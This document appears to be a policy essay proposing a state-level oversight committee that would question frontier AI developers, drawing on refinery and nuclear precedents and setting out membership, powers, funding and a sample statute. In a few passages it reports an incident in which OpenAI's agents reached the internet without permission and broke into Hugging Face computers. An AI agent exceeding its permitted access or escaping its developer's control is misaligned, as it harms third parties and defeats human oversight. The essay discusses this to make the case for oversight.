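The power to give orders didn't prevent every accident. In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's Richmond refinery, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment after the resulting fire. Some Chevron staff had recommended closer checks of such pipes years earlier. The Chemical Safety Board criticised the local rules for leaving the company too much room to decide which safer designs were "feasible", and the authorities tightened them.

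On Thanksgiving night in 2022, a refinery in Martinez released more than 20 tons of dust containing heavy metals over the town. The company failed to alert the county, so people woke up to dust on their cars and gardens without any official warning. County engineers can audit a refinery, but they still depend on it to report a release. The county then set up a committee that included residents to oversee an outside investigation.

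### What separates the bodies that had effects

Nobody has compared similar sites with and without a local body, and the bodies above differ from each other in almost every way. Alaska and Contra Costa had both suffered disasters that people remembered, which may explain both their strong institutions and their safety improvements. Any pattern is therefore a reasonable guess from a few well-described cases.

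The committees differ most clearly in whether someone with power was ready to use their findings. The French regulator could forbid the transformers at Blayais, Congress could keep the tugs in Alaska, and Contra Costa could act on its own. In Charleston, nobody with authority over the tank was ready to use the committee's advice. A right to a written reply is better than nothing, but PG&E had been replying for decades before California attached a consequence to the committee's reports.

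Money matters mostly because it buys independent evidence. The budget doesn't always have to be large, as the lichen tests at Valduc showed, but it has to be reliable, so that a committee can order a test when a question comes up instead of waiting for the next round of grants. The Alaskan council could pay for its share of a major study and later for an investigation into its own funder, while an emergency planning committee that meets in a borrowed room can afford neither.

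Oversight bodies that intervened effectively also asked narrow questions tied to a specific decision. For example, the answer to "What would an oil spill do to the cooling water?" points to a piece of equipment. An operator can answer a general request for more transparency with another brochure. Employees often supplied the right question. At Blayais they raised it through the staff safety committee, and at Valdez they went to the council.

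Having a small audience seems to limit local oversight bodies less than critics suppose. Hardly anyone in France was following the Valduc committee when it collected its lichen, but the operator conceded once newspapers had a measurement to print.

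## Designing an oversight committee for a frontier developer

The people at Valduc knew where to collect lichen because the tritium came from one site. A frontier model is not tied to one place, so anyone designing a committee to question its developer first has to decide whom the committee represents.

### Whose committee it is

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, but San Franciscans are in no more danger from their models than people in Ohio. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, the first patients could be anywhere.

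Data centres do affect the people who live near them. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and its cooling fans and backup generators are noisy. Legislators already treat these problems separately from what the models can do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the EPA every year. The reports would be public except for confidential business information. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill that would have state regulators consider charging data centres above 100 megawatts for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats blocked it. New York has put a moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, and is considering a fund through which data centres would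 pay towards the state's ageing grid, according to *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from the governor's office.

A county can handle these site questions with a committee much like a French nuclear commission. Members would ask how much power and water the site uses, who pays for the new lines, and how often the generators run. They should not ask about the models, because the building's manager may work for a cloud company or a landlord and not know what the models running there can do.

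*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a nonprofit that promotes participatory democracy, makes the same distinction. It would let the people nearby decide where data centres are built, but set safety standards globally so that places don't compete by weakening them. No global body of this kind exists, so in practice a drafter has to choose between a town, a state and a nation.

A national committee would best match the scope of the risk, but Congress would have to create it, and Congress hasn't yet agreed on much simpler measures. A town committee would be the easiest to attend but could do the least, because a town has no power over how a company tests its models. A state has an attorney general who can sue, an agency that receives incident reports, and the power to charge companies. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's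 top 50 private AI companies are in California. State committees would have two weaknesses. Californians would choose the people who oversee a risk that everyone shares, and a developer might have to answer the same question in three states. States could solve the second problem by accepting the answers developers give to other states.

A state committee still needs members who represent particular groups of people. The people closest to being a model's neighbours are those who would have to deal with a disaster first, and the laws' definition of catastrophic risk gives a rough guide to who they are. County health officers and hospitals would face a biological attack, and the people who run water, power and hospital networks would face a large cyberattack. A model that escaped its developer's control would end up on someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the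 people who run those computers would face it first.

The committee's scope is harder to settle. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But a committee that can demand answers about everything will soon have more work than it can handle. According to CalMatters, the experts who advised Newsom in November limited themselves to catastrophic risk. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the committee's legal powers to the subjects in the frontier AI statute and hold one hearing a year where residents can raise any issue and a senior manager from each company must attend.

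### What a Californian city can do alone

SB 53 overrides any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city, county or local agency adopts on or after January 1, 2025, if it specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Silberman and Craig (2025) read the clause the same way in *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*. San Francisco therefore couldn't adopt an ordinance like Contra Costa County's for refineries and send its own engineers to audit OpenAI's safety work.

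The words "specifically" and "catastrophic risk" leave cities some room to act. Zoning, noise and water rules apply to data centres as they do to other large buildings. A city council could also set up a volunteer committee by resolution and invite developers to its meetings, since an invitation they could decline doesn't regulate them.

A contract may not get around the bar. Californian cities often sign development agreements, in which a builder offers public benefits in return for fixed planning rules. State law requires cities to approve each agreement by ordinance, and SB 53 covers ordinances, so a clause obliging an AI developer to answer questions about catastrophic risk could fail. A city would be on firmer ground if it refused to buy AI services from companies that won't answer, because courts usually treat choosing a supplier differently from regulating an industry. No court has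 applied that distinction to SB 53.

None of this stops the legislature from creating a committee itself, but the law would need a clause explaining why members may discuss secrets in closed sessions. State bodies in California generally have to meet in public, and the state constitution requires the legislature to explain any new limit on access to meetings or official documents. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, ends with such an explanation for incident reports.

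New York might be able to create a weak version of this committee without a new statute. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, lets the state's AI office add publication requirements by regulation. The office could therefore probably set up an advisory panel and require developers to publish answers to the panel's questions. Guaranteed funding and a right to see secret documents would almost certainly require legislation.

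### Seats, appointments and conflicts of interest

The only appointment model in the three state laws is for the consortium that will plan California's public computing cluster. The Secretary of Government Operations, who serves the governor, picks four academics and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly picks three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee picks three people from consumer and other public interest groups. Dividing the appointments is sensible, but one official still fills eight of the fourteen seats. Members are unpaid, which works for a single report but would suit a standing committee poorly, because it favours people who are retired or whose employers want them there.

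Developers should attend meetings without a vote, as nuclear operators do in France. Giving them a minority of votes would bring in knowledge, but it would also let them help choose the questions. Limiting them to a minority wouldn't fully protect the committee's independence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, must have more public governors than industry ones, but that people still worry about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. The state should therefore recheck members' interests every year.

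A few members could be chosen by lottery, because they wouldn't owe their seats to anyone. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. A full council like that suits a different job, described below. On a small committee, three lay members might defer to the experts, but they can also ask obvious questions that a specialist would be embarrassed to ask.

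A conflict-of-interest rule that bans committee members from owning any shares in a developer would exclude nearly everyone with a pension, because ordinary index funds hold Google and Meta. The law could ban only direct holdings. Nguyen and colleagues note that technical talent has increasingly moved into private companies, so a ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave very few people who understand the tests. A more realistic rule would require two years between a person's last pay cheque or grant from a developer and joining the committee, and the same gap before a former member may represent a developer in front of it.

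### What members can see

Most members need only the public documents and a right to ask about them. A few should also be cleared to read what companies have redacted. A state can vet these members but can't grant federal security clearances, so they couldn't read classified federal material on weapons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A committee would be a less attractive target if its readers kept no copies.

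New York's AI office may share incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use with "other governmental entities", and these documents stay exempt from public records requests. A committee created by state law should qualify as one of those entities. California's rule is narrower. It lets officials send incident reports and employees' complaints to suitable state agencies but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so the legislature would have to add them.

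Employees are a better source for the committee than any of these documents, since in Alaska and at Blayais they supplied facts that managers hadn't. But SB 53's whistleblower rules wouldn't protect safety staff who took a concern to the committee, so it would miss what they know. A one-line amendment adding the committee to the law's list of approved recipients would protect them.

### Powers

The committee's basic power is to ask a company written questions and get written answers by a fixed date. It should publish each question with its answer, and send any secret details to the cleared readers. A company may refuse to answer, but it has to give its reasons, as the 1990 oil law requires of operators. To avoid the constitutional problems with compelled opinions, the committee should ask for facts about what the company tested, what it found, what it did and when.

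It also helps to require state officials to answer the committee's questions. Under current law, residents can't find out whether anyone read an incident report or why the attorney general dropped a complaint. The committee could ask, and the attorney general's office would have to disclose as much as an investigation allows.

A committee also needs money to hire its own experts, and a way to request an audit when the developer's answer doesn't make sense. The state regulator should decide whether to order the audit and publish its reasons if it refuses. According to CalMatters, California's advisers have suggested that the state, not the developer, might assign the auditor, which would fit this arrangement.

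Giving the committee a veto over releases would be a mistake, because refusing a product requires standards, evidence and a right of appeal, and fifteen part-time members can't provide these every few weeks. It would be better to connect the committee's findings to decisions that officials already make, and there are two good places to do this.

Large developers need a disclosure statement to operate in New York, and they must renew it at least every two years. The legislature could treat the statement as incomplete until the company has answered the committee's overdue questions. The existing penalty of $1,000 a day is too small to matter, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would earn a full year's penalties in about four minutes. Losing the right to operate would be far more serious, but The Paypers (2026) reports that a state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would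 use its enforcement powers against companies that don't register.

California's advisers have also proposed an emergency shutdown order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but developers could ask a court to suspend it, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate afterwards. If the proposal becomes law, the committee should be able to send evidence to the officials who decide whether to order a shutdown, and to question them about the investigation.

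### Who should pay

New York already has most of the machinery for oversight. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act and a former general counsel at a compliance software company. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17.

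The RAISE Act splits these costs among large developers "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. The choice matters a lot, as the worked example below shows.

New York has also paid for research. In January, SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced a $30 million gift from donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, and the state added $25 million. The money created the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 80 researchers will test whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into dangerous behaviour. They will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

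No AI company can cut off donated money, but the money runs out. If the centre spent its $55 million evenly over ten years, it would have $5.5 million a year, or about $69,000 for each researcher, so most of them will need another salary. A larger limit, which Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, is that the centre can study only what companies make public. A committee with a right to answers from the developer could supply some of the information the researchers lack, and the researchers could run tests for the committee.

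Nguyen and colleagues make the strongest argument against industry money. They would keep AI companies' money from influencing the standards that govern those companies, and spend it on shared testing equipment instead. They would also tie any funding agreement to model access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

Their rule is right for standards, but a committee that asks questions doesn't set standards. A company also can't threaten to stop paying a levy, as it could with a voluntary payment. It can still lobby the legislature to shrink the committee's budget or leave the money unspent, as French governments did with the nuclear tax. The law should fix the total, raise it with inflation and let the committee spend it without a new vote each year. SB 53's computing consortium, by contrast, can't start until the legislature appropriates money for it.

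In California, charging a developer for the committee's costs may require a two-thirds vote of both houses. Since 2010 the state constitution has treated most state charges as taxes, which need that vote, unless they only recover the reasonable cost of regulating the payer. That exception probably covers charges for the committee's inspections and audits. It is less certain to cover charges for public meetings, so a careful sponsor would seek a two-thirds vote.

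### A sample statute

This example uses illustrative numbers for a state with five large frontier developers. One committee covers all five, so members can compare the companies and cannot focus on only one.

1. **Members.** Fifteen people vote:
   - four from public health, hospitals, utilities and emergency services, whom the governor appoints
   - three technical experts, whom the state's universities choose
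   - two from unions and two from consumer or civil rights groups, whom legislative leaders appoint
   - three residents whom the state picks by lottery
   - one official from a county with a large data centre, whom the counties' association chooses
2. **Terms.** Members serve three years and can serve twice. A third of the terms end each year.
3. **Division of work.** Three members follow each company and move to another company after two years.
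4. **Cleared readers.** Three members, including at least one who isn't a technical expert, can read redacted documents.
5. **Questions.** The committee can send each company up to 20 questions a quarter.
6. **Deadlines.** Companies have 10 working days to answer a question about a published document, 30 days if the answer needs new analysis, and 72 hours to give a first answer about an incident that is still going on. They have five days to refuse, with reasons.
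7. **Late answers.** The fine is 0.001% of annual revenue a day. That is $500,000 a day for a company with $50 billion.
8. **Audits.** The committee can request up to five a year. The regulator decides within 30 days and explains any refusal.

The budget is $5 million a year, about half of what New York has set aside for the RAISE Act and slightly more than the Alaskan oil council receives.

| Item | Yearly cost |
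|---|---|
| Ten staff at an average of $240,000, including benefits | $2,400,000 |
| Outside experts and tests | $1,200,000 |
| Vetting, travel and secure reading | $400,000 |
| Legal costs and reserve | $400,000 |
| Members' pay: 15 people, 30 days each, $800 a day | $360,000 |
| Public meetings, translation and website | $240,000 |

The audits aren't in the budget because the audited company would pay for them through the regulator.

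Sharing the levy by revenue is simple:

company's share = $5 million × company's revenue ÷ total revenue of all the companies

But the state laws count the revenue of a developer's whole corporate group. If one of the five belongs to a giant advertising or retail business, that company pays for most of the committee, while a specialist AI developer that may create just as much risk pays little. A committee that gets more than half its money from one company also has a conflict of interest when it has to criticise that company. One remedy is to count no more than $100 billion of any group's revenue.

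| Company | Revenue | Share without a cap | Share with a $100 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $2,853,000 | $1,661,000 |
| B | $200 billion | $1,427,000 | $1,661,000 |
| C | $50 billion | $357,000 | $831,000 |
| D | $50 billion | $357,000 | $831,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $7,000 | $17,000 |

With the cap, no company pays more than a third of the budget. Company C's share would equal about nine minutes of its revenue, so the cost isn't a serious objection to the committee. The staff time needed to answer questions is a stronger objection. The limit of 20 questions per company each quarter allows up to 400 a year across the five companies, and each answer will need an engineer and probably a lawyer.

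### Signs that it is failing

A committee can hold every meeting on schedule and still fail. Companies can win over its members, a state can keep it for show, or it can have too much to read. If each of the five companies released a model every three months and filed a quarterly summary of internal risks, the committee would receive 40 long technical documents a year, plus frameworks and incident reports. Each of these failures has signs that can be counted.

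| Failure | What to count each year | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Members and staff who leave to work for a developer; questions a company saw in advance; share of meetings in private | Move members to another company sooner; lengthen the gap before they can represent a developer |
| Tokenism | Advice that arrives after the release it concerns; answers that only quote published documents | Make the regulator reply publicly to each recommendation |
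| Overload | Questions waiting longer than three months; reports nobody has read within 30 days; empty seats | Choose four subjects a year and drop routine reviews |

A company may accept every recommendation because it is well run or because the committee recommends only easy things, so counts of accepted recommendations need interpretation. Somebody other than the committee should do the counting, since the French commissions' own surveys mostly measured whether members liked the service.

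Frazier describes two of these problems at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The board is full of eminent lawyers and former officials with no direct link to users, and it can't keep up with appeals. In 2021 it received more than a million and issued 20 decisions. Critics say that it often picks cases because they are in the news. An AI committee would also be drawn to the latest scandal, so it would help if members agreed on half of its questions at the start of the year.

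### Auditors stationed in the companies

Newsom's September order asked experts to consider requiring large developers to have an independent verification organisation on site. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes these auditors as "embedded" in the labs for regular audits and evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* notes that the order required nothing of the companies. The November recommendations, which also have no legal force, call for licensed organisations that test models throughout development, have enough access to do so properly and give the state unredacted findings.

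An auditor working in the developer's offices would learn far more than a committee. She could read test logs on the day staff wrote them and hear employees' informal complaints. She would do better on almost every technical question than fifteen part-time members relying on documents.

An auditor might come to like the people she works with at a lab, or want a job there. Nuclear regulators deal with this by moving their resident inspectors to a new plant after a few years. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are also "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Having the state license auditors and assign them to labs would reduce that pressure, though California doesn't have to finish the key work on its auditor register until December 2027.

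On-site auditors would report privately to the state, so the public would learn nothing from their work unless the state chose to share it. A committee could publicly ask the auditors what they had checked and how many of their warnings the company had acted on, without asking for secret details. The two serve different purposes, but the committee would depend on the auditors much more than they would on it.

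### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it with trained moderators and make recommendations. One Project wants assemblies to set the limits that AI companies must respect, and experts to turn those limits into standards. It cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, though supporters may not be willing to give up their weekends to serve on one.

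The best precedent is Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 citizens and a judge as chair and met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. It recommended much wider access than politicians had expected, and voters agreed by 66% to 34% in 2018. One Project also cites France's climate convention but wrongly calls its recommendations binding. The French government weakened or dropped many of the 149 proposals, and in 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

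Frazier's council would have more influence over developers. It would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out how a model should behave, from drafts by developers, researchers and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the federal testing office, would check the drafts. Developers would not have to follow any of the constitutions, but the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. Purchasing rules are a good way to influence developers because they need no new regulator. A similar council could decide which safety information a developer must publish before it can sell to the state.

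Assemblies are well suited to questions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable for a useful model, but badly suited to monitoring a company, because they disband once they have reported. A state could call one every few years to set the committee's priorities, and the committee could then seek answers from the company.

### Company-run bodies

Companies have also set up their own oversight. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, goes further, and has more power over the company than any public committee has over an operator. Its trustees, who can't own Anthropic shares directly, elect a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive.

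The trustees don't have to answer anyone's questions. They choose their own successors and don't meet in public, and outsiders can't tell whether they are quietly succeeding or doing nothing. A public committee could still make use of the trust by asking it each year whether it had seen the company's full risk reports, whether it had objected to a release, and what had happened next, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

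Meta was right to put $130 million into an irrevocable trust when it started its Oversight Board, so that the board couldn't lose the next year's budget for making an embarrassing decision. A legislature could copy this by collecting the first three years of the levy in advance.

### Is a local committee the wrong tool?

A sceptic can make a good case against all of this. The harm isn't local, so the members have no special knowledge of it, unlike the people at Gravelines who understood their own coast. Models change every few weeks, too often for a committee that meets every few months to keep up. The most important facts are secret. Meanwhile, California and New York are building registers of auditors, enforcement units and testing centres, and $5 million would pay for about 20 more specialists to work in them. Worst of all, a weak committee could do harm, because a developer with a dangerous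 model could point to its regular meetings with the public, and legislators might feel they had dealt with the matter.

A town committee is poorly suited to answering questions about models. No committee would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which was over before OpenAI recognised it. If a state can afford auditors with full access or a committee, but not both, it should pay for the auditors.

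A committee would have helped after the break-in, because the state had no right to a report and OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. A committee with a right to written answers could have asked when anyone at the company first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, who decided to resume testing, and what that person knew. OpenAI would have had to answer or refuse in public within days. Asking those questions takes no technical training, and a health officer or a hospital's security chief would probably think of them.

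Adding specialists to a state office wouldn't replace the committee, because the office works mostly with confidential reports and has its own reasons to avoid embarrassment, whereas the committee must work in public. Local members' lack of specialist knowledge matters less if the seats go to people who would have to respond to an attack, because they know things about hospitals and water systems that AI developers don't.

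The hardest risk to address is that the committee could give a bad company a good name. Publishing companies' late and evasive answers helps, because the committee's record can then embarrass a company that tries to use it as a credential. The law could also forbid developers from citing the committee's work in advertising. A cautious legislature could limit the committee to incidents for the first three years, with a smaller staff but the same right to answers. If companies' replies were empty and no official acted on them, the state could close the committee and give the money to the state's auditors.
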